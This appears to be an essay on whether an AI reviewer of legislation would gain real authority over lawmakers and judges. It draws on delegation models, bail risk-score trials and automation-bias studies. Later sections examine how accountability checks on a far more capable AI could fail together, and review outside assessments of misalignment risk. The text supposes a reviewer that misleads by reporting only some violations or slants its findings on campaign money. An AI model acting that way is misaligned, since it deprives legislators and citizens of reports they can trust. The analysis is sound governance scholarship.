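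An AI reviewer in a partnership could help legislators, as it does in Kieffaber's republic, by giving its view of several caps while they were still drafting. Legislators now rely on their lawyers' guesses about which caps judges will accept. If the reviewer's answers were advisory, legislators could disagree and explain why. But if the answers were binding, as they are in the republic, the legislature would have no part in deciding what free speech permits.

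### Public reasons and membership of a community

In *Public Constitutional AI*, Abiri (2024) gives two reasons why AI authority lacks legitimacy, and both would apply to Judge.AI even if it worked as Kieffaber assumes. One, the "opacity deficit," is that people cannot follow how an advanced model reaches a decision. A state can cure some opacity by forcing a company to disclose its secrets or by hiring experts to explain a complicated system. But deep learning, the method behind current models, stores what it has learned as patterns of numbers that even specialists cannot read as reasons. Citizens who cannot learn the reasons for a decision cannot judge whether officials used their power properly.

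Models do write out reasons, and Posner and Saran found GPT-5's short opinions clear and accurate. A model's written reasons may not describe what produced its answer, but the war crimes experiment showed that this is also true of judges. People mostly assess a court by whether its published reasons stand up to criticism. They also expect a judge who relies on a reason today to follow it in the next case, and models whose answers change with the wording of the question do not meet that expectation. Better models might, so the opacity deficit seems to me serious but could shrink.

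Abiri's "political community deficit" would remain. He draws on the constitutional scholar Robert Post, who argues that people trust judges partly because judges commit to living in the community their judgments help shape. An AI system cannot belong to such a community. Post compares its decisions to those of a jury that takes an opinion poll to avoid deciding for itself what is reasonable. Abiri illustrates the limits of such systems with Delphi, a research model trained on 1.7 million moral judgments, which answered that it was wrong to kill a tyrant but acceptable to kill a "Tyrant" with a capital letter. Delphi is too old to show much about current models, but the argument about membership does not depend on it, because even a model that made no such mistakes would not have to live under the government that voters elected with or without a spending cap.

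Kyritsis offers a partial reply, because he denies that every institution must speak for the people. A court can contribute impartiality, and an outsider may be more impartial than a member. Most of the European Court of Human Rights judges who objected to Britain's ban on prisoners voting were not British. But even though Britain had agreed to that court by treaty and the judges could explain and defend their views, Parliament resisted them for years. A reviewer may not need to be a member, but an outsider has more to do to win acceptance.

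Abiri's own remedy is for citizens to draft the principles that guide AI systems, which a company such as Anthropic now writes for its own models. Citizens would draft this AI constitution through hearings, assemblies and consultations, and developers would train every leading model used in the country on it. Public bodies called AI courts would then work out how its principles apply to concrete cases. For example, citizens rather than the company that built the model could decide how much weight a reviewer should give to an equal political voice when it conflicts with free speech.

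This remedy weakens the reviewer's independence. If the drafting and reviewing models learn from the same document and worked cases, their values will probably become more alike, and so may their mistakes. Judges and legislators share a constitution too, but they come to it with different training and experience. Abiri's scheme would also still need someone to answer for a particular finding. The head of a review office could do that. She could defend the finding on the 10,000-dollar cap before the legislature, and she would vote in the next election under whatever rule the legislature passed. But she can answer for the finding only if she has checked it herself and would have rejected it if she had thought it wrong.

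## Would lawmakers and judges come to defer to an AI reviewer?

Legislators, too, can take responsibility for acting on a finding only if they have checked it. In the example, they can pass any bill the AI reviewer objects to, so they keep formal authority. But if they regularly accept findings on questions they have not examined, the reviewer has much of the real authority over the outcome.

### How an adviser can come to decide

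In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) modelled this gap between a superior and a subordinate, such as a board of directors and its managers. The superior can always overrule the subordinate. Both investigate the options. The superior learns which one suits her best with probability E, and the subordinate learns which one suits him best with probability e. If she learns hers, she picks it. If only he learns his, he recommends it, and she accepts because picking blindly or doing nothing would be worse for her. His view therefore prevails with probability (1 − E)e.

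Let the legislature be the superior and the AI reviewer the subordinate. Suppose the legislature's committees can work out for themselves what a bill would do to challengers 60 per cent of the time, and the reviewer can do so 50 per cent of the time. The reviewer's view prevails on one bill in five:

(1 − 0.6) × 0.5 = 0.20

Some years later the committees have cut their research staff and succeed only 10 per cent of the time, while a better reviewer succeeds 95 per cent of the time:

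(1 − 0.1) × 0.95 = 0.855

The reviewer now settles more than five bills in six, although nobody has changed the law on who decides.

The result assumes that the two investigations succeed or fail independently, that each side learns everything or nothing, and that the two sides' aims are close enough for uninformed legislators to do better by following the advice than by ignoring it. An AI reviewer's "aims" can mean whatever its training and instructions lead it to favour. The model suits factual questions, such as how many leaflets 10,000 dollars will buy, better than the question of what free speech permits, on which many legislators have a view before they investigate.

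An adviser's view can prevail without changing the outcome. If the legislature and the reviewer would prefer the same option on 80 per cent of bills, only 17 per cent of bills (0.855 × 0.2) differ from what a fully informed legislature would have chosen. In the earlier case the figure was 4 per cent.

### Why a better adviser gets less checking

The cut in research staff may be deliberate. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior gains less from investigating a question herself when her subordinate usually knows the answer and usually makes a choice she can accept. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, applied this to a person who works with an AI system. The system needs no extra effort to investigate, so only the person has to decide how hard to work. They warn that people may "fall asleep at the wheel", and in their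 model people put in less effort even when they keep the right to decide.

Under the simple cost of effort that Athey and colleagues use as an example, a legislature that keeps formal authority would find its best option for itself with probability E = 1 − βe. β is the share of that option's benefit that the legislature would still get from the option the AI recommends.

| Benefit legislators get from the AI's choice (β) | Reviewer finds out (e) | Legislature finds out (E) | Reviewer's view prevails |
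|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50% | 60% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 95% | 24% | 72% |
| 0.3 | 95% | 72% | 27% |

The reviewer gains influence between the top two rows only because it gets better at its job. In the bottom row it is just as capable, but legislators dislike its recommendations and do their own research to avoid depending on it. Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation may sometimes want a less reliable AI, or even one whose choices annoy the staff, because either would keep people working.

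A mediocre AI can also leave everyone worse off than no AI. Suppose legislators without one always identify the policy they want, which gives citizens 80 per cent of the benefit of the best policy. The country then adopts an AI that identifies the best policy 40 per cent of the time. If legislators would be equally happy with the AI's choice, they cut their own success rate to 60 per cent, and citizens get 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64 of the possible benefit instead of 0.80. On these assumptions, citizens gain only if the AI succeeds more than 80 per cent of the time.

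### One seat on a court of nine

An AI system could gain influence inside a court in a similar way. Suppose it holds one of nine seats, and each of the other eight judges votes independently and is equally likely to vote either way. The AI's vote changes the result only when the others split four to four. That happens in 70 of the 256 possible voting patterns, or 27 per cent of cases. Each human judge's vote is decisive equally often.

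Now suppose three of the judges always vote as the AI does. The AI then controls four votes, including its own, so it decides the result unless the other five judges all vote the same way. They do so in only 2 of the 32 possible voting patterns, so the AI is decisive in the other 30, or 94 per cent.

| Judges who always follow the AI | Cases in which its vote is decisive |
|---|---|
| 0 | 27% |
| 1 | 55% |
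| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 94% |
| 4 | 100% |

If three judges follow the AI, each of the five independent judges casts the deciding vote in only 6 per cent of cases, even though the AI formally still has just one vote in nine.

Real judges do not vote at random, and when a court is unanimous, no single vote decides the outcome. A judge who studies a case and reaches the same view as the AI is not deferring to it. Vote counts can't distinguish agreement from deference, but an experiment can if it compares what judges do with and without the AI's advice.

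### Judges and risk scores

The best such experiment concerns bail. Many American courts use scores that predict whether an arrested person will miss a court date or commit a new crime if released. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a trial of one of these scores in Dane County, Wisconsin. In about half of the 1,891 hearings, chosen at random, the judge saw the score and its recommendation, either to require cash bail or to release the person without payment.

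Judges' decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5 per cent of cases when they saw it and 69.9 per cent when they did not, so most of the agreement was not deference. On balance, seeing the recommendation changed about one in five of the decisions that would otherwise have gone against it. It did not make the judges measurably more accurate. The score alone would have done worse, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would not have offended.

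In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review other studies of risk scores and likewise conclude that the scores have had modest effects at most, with frequent overrides and no sign of over-reliance. They cite research by Stevenson and Doleac, which found that the influence of a sentencing tool in Virginia fell over time. They also describe work by Angelova and colleagues in which a minority of judges did better than the algorithm, apparently by making good use of facts it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicted little.

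These results should reassure people who fear that judges obey any machine. They are weaker evidence about a good AI reviewer, because the scores were crude. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that most came from old-fashioned statistical formulas, and that six pretrial tools achieved between 0.64 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, e was low, and a judge with her own view had good reason to ignore the advice.

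### Generative AI in courts and government

Language models offer judges much more than a score. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a field experiment with 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan, about half of all trial judges in the country. The researchers built an assistant called JudgeGPT from OpenAI's GPT-4 models and a library of Pakistani rulings and statutes. They randomly assigned 1,197 judges to receive the assistant with training in how to use it, 180 to receive it with only a general course on law and technology, and 182 to take the general course without the assistant.

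Judges who had the training sent about 212 more prompts than the control group, compared with 25 more for judges who got the assistant and the general course. Districts with a typical share of trained judges resolved about 6.3 per cent more cases a year, and the rate of appeals did not rise.

In the chat logs, nearly 60 per cent of the judges' prompts sought information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had already reached a conclusion and wanted help writing it up. In another fifth, judges handed over part of the judging, asking the assistant to assess the right decision, supply the reasoning or write an order with little guidance. Mehmood and colleagues did not measure how often judges adopted those answers, or whether any case came out differently, so the logs show only that real authority could have moved to the assistant. The training led judges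 to use the assistant more for summaries and better prose, and less for open-ended legal questions.

Some judges have relied on AI too readily. R Street, an American think tank, reports that federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey had to withdraw rulings after litigants pointed out invented quotations, misstated case outcomes and allegations that nobody had made. The litigants had a strong reason to read closely, and an invented quotation is easier to expose than a one-sided reading of a free-speech clause.

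Lawmakers and their staff are using AI for more than research. *AI use surges among policymakers* (Hawkins, 2026) reports a survey of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff in which 27 per cent said that AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17 per cent in 2025. That put AI level with experts and web searches. People can be informed by a source without deferring to it, but they may not notice how much it has shaped their view.

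### Who follows advice that is wrong?

Deference does the most harm when the advice is mistaken. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice despite contrary evidence, and some people are much more prone to it than others. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with members of the public on identification tasks. When the AI gave wrong advice on an easy task, the predicted chance of following it was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

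People seem less likely to over-rely on an AI when they have expertise and a real stake in the task. Of the experiments collected in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four did not. The four that did not all tested experts on work like their own. Many of the nine paid online workers to judge matters they knew little about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend.

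Judges who read an AI reviewer's finding on constitutional law are experts in the subject. Most legislators are not constitutional lawyers, and they vote on everything from fisheries to pensions, so the research on the public may apply to them better than the research on specialists.

The effort of disagreeing also affects whether people defer. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions and were less likely to correct mistakes when a correction took extra work. In the example, legislators who reject an adverse finding on the spending cap have to defend their decision in public, while those who accept it can drop the cap. The requirement to give a public defense is meant to make legislators take rights seriously, but it also makes disagreeing with the reviewer harder than agreeing.

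Advice can change people's decisions substantially even when they don't fully follow it. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 South Korean employees chose a pension portfolio, then revised it after seeing either a bold or a cautious AI recommendation. The average difference between the two groups' final choices was about 37 per cent of the difference between the recommendations. Suppose one model recommended a spending cap of 50,000 dollars and another recommended 150,000. If legislators responded as the employees did, the caps they passed would differ by about 37,000 dollars on average, solely because of which model they consulted. Two leading models in the pension study did give substantively different recommendations from the same information.

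### Do people and AI decide better together?

Legislators who keep the final say might not manage to combine the reviewer's strengths with their own. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments and found that people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to gain when the people were better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better, because people overrode good advice. Losses were typical in decision tasks. The Wisconsin trial fits this pattern only partly, since the judges were better than the score but gained nothing from seeing it.

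People who think the reviewer is better than the legislature can use this to argue for deference, since in their view legislators probably make the law worse each time they overrule it. But the experiments used tasks with known answers, and the 200,000-dollar cap has no known answer. Legislators who reject a finding on that cap may simply weigh free speech and political equality differently from the system's designers. If people come to treat such disagreements as mistakes, the reviewer will gain authority on questions where it has no record of accuracy.

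Legislators might lose few votes by approving an AI reviewer's findings without checking them. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people about bail, sentencing and arbitration decisions. Participants thought decisions by an algorithm were less fair than decisions by a person. Overall, this gap in perceived fairness disappeared when a person reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and kept final authority, even if that person barely scrutinised it, though for some groups the gap only narrowed.

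### The effect of reviewing every bill

Courts have strong powers but use them on few laws. British judges have made two or three declarations of incompatibility a year. An AI reviewer could examine every bill and amendment and, if asked, every statute already in force. Even if legislators followed it less faithfully than they follow judges, it could influence far more laws.

More findings also mean less attention for each. Aghion and Tirole show that a superior with many subordinates checks each one less and so loses real authority to them. Suppose the legislature's staff can settle 60 questions a year themselves, and the reviewer can settle 95 per cent of whatever it examines. If it examines 100 questions, the staff settle 60 and the reviewer's view prevails on 38 of the other 40. If it examines 600, the staff still settle only 60, and the reviewer's view prevails on 513 of the other 540,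 more than thirteen times as many as before.

Legislators would probably give more attention to some bills than to others. Aghion and Tirole note that a sensible superior may build a reputation for intervening only in matters important to her. The legislature could study the spending cap carefully and accept the reviewer's view on minor bills. But many small findings can add up to a settled approach to free speech that no legislator chose, and some bills turn out to be more important than they looked.

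Time pressure makes this worse. In another version of the model, the superior can start checking only after the proposal arrives, and delay is harmful. The more urgent the decision, the less she checks, and if she trusts the subordinate enough, she does not check at all. Legislatures often vote on late amendments within days or hours. An AI system could examine such an amendment in minutes, and its finding might be the only analysis anyone had time to read.

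It is unclear whether constant exposure makes people more deferential or more sceptical. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) describes a model in which a judge becomes more responsive to recommendations as she sees them in a larger share of her cases. If that is right, a trial that shows judges a score in half their cases will underestimate how much the score affects their decisions when they see it in every case. But the model assumes this pattern, and the Virginia tool lost influence as judges got used to it.

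An official count of rejected findings also would not show whether lawmakers defer to the reviewer. Governments already trim bills to suit the judges they expect to face, and with an AI reviewer they could test 50 drafts in an afternoon and introduce the one that drew no objection. The public record would then show hardly any conflict between the legislature and the reviewer. Aghion and Tirole similarly argue that anyone who measures real authority in firms by how often superiors overrule their subordinates has to allow for proposals that the subordinates never made. Here, the count would miss the bills that legislators held back to avoid an objection.

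### Why legislators might ignore it

People in politics often have strong reasons to ignore good advice. Sitting members who propose the 10,000-dollar cap to protect their seats want it because it shuts challengers out, so they would learn nothing new from an accurate finding that it does. New Zealand's Attorney-General already reports on bills much as the AI reviewer would, and legislators there passed the ban on prisoners voting despite an adverse report.

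The reviewer would therefore have most influence where legislators have no strong views and least where their own interests are at stake, which would make it a weak check on laws like the 10,000-dollar cap. An adverse finding could still help by giving opponents and journalists something to quote, since legislators might fear that criticism much as Canadian politicians fear being accused of openly overriding rights. But the majority would then be under pressure because voters cared about the finding, not because anyone believed the reviewer was right.

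People who have deferred for a long time can also stop. American courts long deferred to expert agencies when a statute was unclear, under a doctrine named after the Supreme Court's *Chevron* decision. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) quotes Justice John Paul Stevens during deliberations on that case: "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." He was describing Aghion and Tirole's uninformed superior almost exactly. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended that deference, and no agency could prevent it. But judges had kept interpreting statutes in other cases, so they still had the skills to take the work back. A legislature that had closed its research offices would find it harder to stop deferring.

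The legislature might instead get AI counsel of its own. Caputo argues that AI could let Congress and the courts question large and technical records at much lower cost, and test an agency's reasoning instead of taking it on trust. The same tools could help a legislature question the reviewer. Suppose they raised the share of bills on which the legislature finds the answer for itself from 10 to 60 per cent. A reviewer that prevailed on 95 per cent of the remaining bills would then prevail on 38 per cent of all bills instead of 86.

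This works only if legislators understand what their counsel tells them. If they accept its answers unchecked, real authority has only moved from the reviewer to another AI system, which may make the same mistakes. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports a small experiment, with 69 people, on how people combine advice from rival advisers. Participants made forecasts about municipal tasks and, in some rounds, saw advice labelled as coming from an organisation's AI and from a personal AI. They gave some weight to each and about a third to their own first judgment.

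The experiment also tested shifting the organisation's advice to cancel out the personal AI's error. This made the final forecasts more accurate on average, though some error remained. An AI reviewer designed this way would overstate its objection to the spending cap whenever it expected the legislature's counsel to downplay the problem. Legislators might then reach better decisions, but they could no longer take the reviewer's finding as a plain statement of how serious the problem was.

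Each party would probably want its own counsel, and the minority might not welcome the majority's counsel any more than it welcomes the reviewer. Aghion and Tirole think that when several superiors have conflicting aims, each may have more reason to inform itself and less reason to rely on the others, although a subordinate can sometimes play them off against each other. A minority that distrusted both the reviewer and the majority's counsel would have good reason to work out for itself how many households a challenger could reach with 10,000 dollars.

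## Could legal limits keep a far more capable AI reviewer from dominating?

A minority that works out for itself how many households 10,000 dollars will reach can catch an AI reviewer's mistake. It could do much less about a reviewer whose reasoning nobody could follow. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that institutions can check one another only while overseers can assess those they oversee. He thinks theories of government have taken this ability for granted because everyone who governed was human. If he is right, the law could set limits on a far more capable reviewer, but nobody could tell whether it was keeping to them.

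### A limited office for a superior system

Rost does not discuss an AI that rules the world. He asks whether a superior system could safely hold a limited office, which he defines by five conditions:

1. The system is far more capable than any person or human institution at many of the tasks of government, and it has a defined role there.
2. The constitution confines its authority to a specified area.
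3. Human institutions keep full authority over everything else.
4. Those institutions can constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve the role.
5. They must also reauthorise it periodically.

A sufficiently capable AI reviewer of legislation would fit this description. Rost assumes that the system at least tries to do its job, so the problems he finds would remain even if its designers had given it good aims. He applies six tests and rejects any proposal that fails even one.

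| Test | What it asks | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | Must it show its reasoning, answer for its decisions and face consequences? | Depends on technical progress |
| Correction | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | Do the people it governs control its power? | Fails, and needs new theory |
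| Limited scope | Does it do only what lower institutions cannot? | Fails, but better design may help |
| Resilience | Does government still work if it breaks down? | Fails, but better design may help |

The failure of legitimacy depends on the difference between opacity and incomprehensibility. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, if they were warned about its limits. The developer kept the method secret, but people could have examined it if it had been disclosed. Rost calls this opacity. A system is incomprehensible if people could see every step of its reasoning and still not follow it. Rost concedes that engineers might solve the problem without any new theory if AI systems turn out to be merely opaque.

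People can narrow an overbearing institution's powers or replace its officials. Neither remedy would keep a far more capable AI reviewer from dominating, because neither would close the gap in ability that causes the domination.

Rost thinks the system's scope would grow in three ways. Legislators who liked its work on election law might ask it to review policing and tax as well. In a crisis it might act beyond its remit and receive approval afterwards. The boundaries of its remit would also be unclear, since almost any statute affects somebody's rights. A single reviewer of every bill could also repeat one flaw throughout the law, and the legislature might have no backup.

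### Why the checks might fail together

The central step in Rost's argument is about accountability, which he explains using central banks. Elected governments let these banks set interest rates independently but still supervise them. The banks publish minutes of their meetings, their leaders answer questions from legislators, and politicians can appoint different leaders.

Suppose a central bank must keep inflation near 2 per cent and inflation rises to 6. Transparency has failed if the bank's minutes are uninformative, but legislators can still see that something has gone wrong. Answerability and sanctions still work, because legislators can question the bank's governor, with help from their own economists, and replace her if her answers are poor.

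Rost expects all three checks to fail together if the AI system is far more capable than the legislators, because each depends on their ability to evaluate its work. They could not follow its published reasons, judge its answers to their questions or tell whether it should be replaced.

Suppose each of the three checks fails in 10 per cent of the cases where people need it. If the failures are unrelated, all three fail together in one case in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if they all fail in the same cases, because overseers cannot judge the system's work, they fail together in one case in ten.

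Sanctions raise further problems. Kolt points out that companies may not want to build in penalties that cost them business, that people may be unable to disable a system more capable than they are, and that threats may not deter a system whose motives differ from ours.

People can judge a central bank by the inflation rate, but no published figure shows how well a court has protected free speech. This difficulty would exist however intelligent the reviewer was. Rost suggests restricting a superior system to areas where people can assess its results, and much of constitutional review falls outside those areas.

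### When checking is easier than finding

Overseers can sometimes check an answer that they could not have produced themselves. For example, most people need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to confirm that those numbers are right.

Some legal problems are hard to find but easy to verify. Suppose one provision lets an official demand a candidate's accounts within a day, another disqualifies candidates who file late, and a third exempts sitting members. Each looks harmless alone, but together they let the government disqualify challengers. A country with 40,000 statutory provisions has more than ten trillion possible groups of three, so nobody could search them all by hand. Once the AI reviewer points out these three, a legislator can read them in a few minutes and see the problem.

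Rost argues that a superior system would lose its advantage if it had to reason only in ways people can follow. This example suggests that it would lose only part of that advantage. The reviewer could search for objections in any way, as long as it supported each one with an argument people could check. That rule would exclude objections with no such argument, and some may exist. Kolt quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier's guess that AI systems will find legal loopholes "beyond human comprehension".

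Legislators can check an AI reviewer's claim that three provisions combine to exclude challengers, but to check its claim that no such combination exists, they would have to repeat the search. The reviewer's approval therefore deserves much less trust than its objections, and the law should not let approval protect a statute from later challenge. Even with that rule, the reviewer could still mislead people by reporting only some of the violations it found.

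The method also does not settle the dispute over the 200,000-dollar cap. That dispute is more about values than facts, so the reviewer's greater ability may not give it an answer that others have reason to accept as better.

### Would rival reviewers help?

Rost considers a single system because it is the simplest case, but he grants that several systems with different aims might check one another. Using several systems would most clearly change his conclusions about resilience, since the others could keep working if one broke down.

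Rival AI reviewers are most useful when people can check their findings. Suppose three reviewers each miss 20 per cent of serious violations. If their misses are unrelated, all three miss the same violation only 0.8 per cent of the time, and legislators need only one reviewer to give them an argument they can verify. The real figure would probably be higher because AI models tend to make the same mistakes. The reviewers would also need a reason to expose one another, which they might lack if one ministry owned all three.

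When rival systems disagree about something people cannot check, legislators learn that the answer is uncertain, but not which system to believe. Agreement proves little, since the systems may share a bias. Rost's step therefore holds in a weaker form, because rivalry can make up for some of the ability overseers lack, but not the ability to choose between two arguments they don't understand.

Competition among reviewers also does not guarantee non-domination. The feudal lords in Vermeule's example restrained one another, but that did not give their peasants a vote. Citizens would need their own means of controlling the whole group of reviewers, such as a legislature that could overrule all of them.

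Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, look for checks outside the AI systems. They treat some advanced systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside the people, the state and businesses, and want each of the four to check the others. They distinguish five kinds of power: economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical. This distinction helps to show what legal limits can miss, because a law that denies a reviewer any authority over bills still leaves it with epistemic power, meaning influence over what people believe to be true.

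### Is domination inevitable?

Rost calls a gap in ability "radical" when overseers can no longer assess the system well enough to sustain the usual checks, so these checks fail under a radical gap almost by definition. His argument does not establish whether a particular reviewer has reached that point, or whether it would do so on every question at once. A system might be far beyond human understanding when it predicts how a spending cap will affect an election, yet easy to check when it quotes a statute.

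A related complaint is that tests designed for human institutions were bound to condemn a superhuman one. Rost replies that the tests give mixed results for existing institutions, with central banks largely passing the accountability test and emergency powers causing more trouble. This shows that the tests are not biased against every institution, but not that greater ability must lead to domination.

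Another gap in the argument is that overseers need to understand a system's work to reward or punish it fairly, but not to stop using it. A majority of 251 legislators could end the reviewer's role without understanding any of its findings. They might dismiss a good reviewer by mistake, so they could no longer hold it accountable in any useful sense, but they would still have some control. Rost himself asks that overriding the system not require abilities people lack.

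He can reply that such control may exist in law but not in practice. If the reviewer usually does better than the legislature, legislators will find it hard to justify dismissing it, and they may give it more work each year. The history of emergency powers gives this some support. Cincinnatus, appointed dictator of Rome in 458 BC, resigned sixteen days later when the crisis was over, but twentieth-century governments often kept emergency powers much longer. This is reason to expect the danger to grow as the gap in ability widens, but it doesn't prove that every limited role ends in domination.

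### How much present assurance rests on limited ability

Evidence about current models supports part of Rost's worry. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model having aims its developers did not intend, was low, partly because the models probably lacked strong hidden abilities. It also listed as a limitation that abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

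Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the argument on behalf of METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, rather than because of safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

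Assurance of this kind weakens as models improve, so a government could not simply apply it to a far more capable reviewer. It may also be of little use for today's reviewers, since a model that cannot cause a catastrophe might still be able to slant its findings on campaign money. The review was fairly light and based only on the company's internal report, but its main point does not depend on technical detail.

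Better access does not solve the problem. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Good test results may show only that the model learned during training to do well on the tests.

One check on an AI company can still fail without the others failing, as with central banks. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic said could help other developers. The public lost much of the transparency, but METR had still seen the evidence and could publish its main conclusions. It could also disagree with the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted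 that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. However, METR was mostly assessing work by people, and even then it found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Aims for citizens, means for experts

People have always relied on experts whose work they cannot fully judge. Christiano (2015), in *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State*, tries to reconcile this with democracy by dividing the work: citizens choose society's aims, including the limits on how anyone may pursue them and the trade-offs between them, and experts find the means. Legislators belong mostly with the experts, since Christiano, in an earlier passage quoted in a critical post on Bleeding Heart Libertarians, gives them the task of devising means through legislation.

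He leaves aims to citizens because he thinks modern societies have no public standard of moral expertise. One person may understand justice better than another, but people will disagree about who that is. An official who gave the supposed moral experts more power would favour some citizens' interests over others'.

Christiano names four ways to keep experts working for citizens:

- **Solidarity:** citizens can rely on parties and associations that share their aims.
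- **Overlapping knowledge:** people who understand part of a subject can check the specialists and explain their work to others.
- **Competition:** rival experts have reasons to expose one another's mistakes.
- **Sanctions:** experts who serve citizens badly can lose their influence or position.

At first he thought it was enough for experts to actually pursue citizens' aims. The philosopher Snježana Prijić-Samaržija persuaded him that citizens also need good reason to believe that experts are doing so. On his revised view, a reviewer that served citizens perfectly would still fall short in an important way if nobody could tell. He thinks the four mechanisms can provide this confidence without requiring voters to become specialists, because other experts will warn them when someone's work is seriously deficient.

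People can check an expert's work when their knowledge overlaps with the expert's. A lawyer can check an economist's use of a statute, and another economist can check the figures. This safeguard is weak when the expert is a far more capable AI. If no person understands any part of the AI reviewer's reasoning, only other AI systems can point out its errors. A rule requiring the reviewer's objections to be ones people can check would restore some of the overlap.

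Judgments about rights can only partly be separated into aims and means. With the 10,000-dollar cap, nearly everyone agrees on the aim of giving challengers a fair chance to reach voters, and the reviewer can supply the facts about printing costs. *The Division of Democratic Labor* describes a similar arrangement, in which citizens rely on experts for the factual beliefs behind their judgments of justice. But the dispute over the 200,000-dollar cap is about the trade-off between free speech and an equal political voice, and Christiano holds that citizens should decide trade-offs.

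Citizens could settle some of these trade-offs in advance through their representatives, who might enact a rule that any spending cap must let a candidate buy five leaflets per household. If one leaflet per household costs 20,000 dollars, no cap could be lower than 100,000 dollars. The reviewer would apply the rule, and anyone could check its arithmetic. But somebody has to choose five rather than two or ten, and sitting members have an interest in that choice too.

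Christiano thinks democratic rights, basic liberties and an economic minimum are public standards, and that a law violating them loses some of its authority even if a majority supports it. A reviewer could point out plain violations of these standards without claiming any special moral wisdom. Waldron's point about disagreement still applies in harder cases, such as when people accept the right to free speech but disagree about what it requires.

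Facts can also change what people think a right requires. Christiano gives the example of sexual harassment, where for a long time many people did not realise that open sexual talk in an office could intimidate women and keep them from speaking. Even some of the women affected may not have seen this clearly. He argues that people sincerely committed to equality could have made the same mistake. An AI reviewer might find such effects earlier, but it would then influence citizens' aims as well as inform them about means.

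### What should the reviewer be allowed to do?

Legal limits can control what happens after an AI reviewer makes a finding, even if they cannot make the reviewer less capable. The main designs differ in what the reviewer may do and who can respond to it.

| Power | Who can answer | Failure it prevents | Failure it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private advice | The legislators who receive it | The reviewer cannot block a law | Influence that the public cannot see |
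| Public declaration | Legislators, experts and the public | Secret influence | Legislators may ignore it or defer to it |
| Delaying veto | The legislature, after a wait | Hasty laws that nobody has examined | Delay can decide urgent questions |
| Referral to a human court | The parties and the judges | An AI system making the final decision | Judges may defer, and remain unelected |
| Binding veto | Only those who can amend the constitution | Legislators ignoring a sound objection | No ordinary democratic control |
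| Any of these, with expiry | Whoever decides on renewal | Power that lasts through inaction | Renewal out of habit |

Private advice gives legislators the most freedom, since they can drop a bad bill without embarrassment. It is also the hardest power for anyone else to contest. If the reviewer privately advises ministers to raise a spending cap and they do, supporters of a lower cap may never learn why they lost.

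A **public declaration** lets opponents, journalists and rival systems examine the reviewer's reasons, so it uses the checks that depend on overlapping knowledge and competition. It also leaves the decision with people whom voters can remove. But it works only if somebody acts on it. Under a comparable European Union procedure, national parliaments can make the European Commission reconsider a proposed law, though the Commission may keep it. Rost recounts that in 2012 twelve parliaments used this procedure against a proposal on the right to collective action. The Commission withdrew the proposal, but said this was because member governments did not support it. A declaration against the 10,000-dollar cap might likewise succeed mainly when the majority was already uneasy about the cap.

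The reviewer gets more power from a **delaying veto**, under which the legislature can pass the bill again after, say, six months. This gives people time to check an objection, which is useful for complicated bills that a government wants to rush. Its effect depends on timing. If legislators pass the 10,000-dollar cap four months before an election, the delay protects that year's challengers. But if the cap is already law and the reviewer objects to a bill that would raise it, the same delay keeps the low cap in force for another election. The delay also doesn't help if nobody can assess the objection by the time it ends.

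With **referral to a human court**, the AI reviewer can start a case but cannot decide it. Affected people can present evidence at a hearing, which the reviewer alone does not provide. Judges could reject any objection that lacks an argument they and the parties can check. If the court had strong review, it would raise its own problems of political equality. The reviewer would also influence which laws the judges examined. If it refers 30 bills out of 600, the judges may never consider the other 570, so citizens should keep the right to bring cases themselves.

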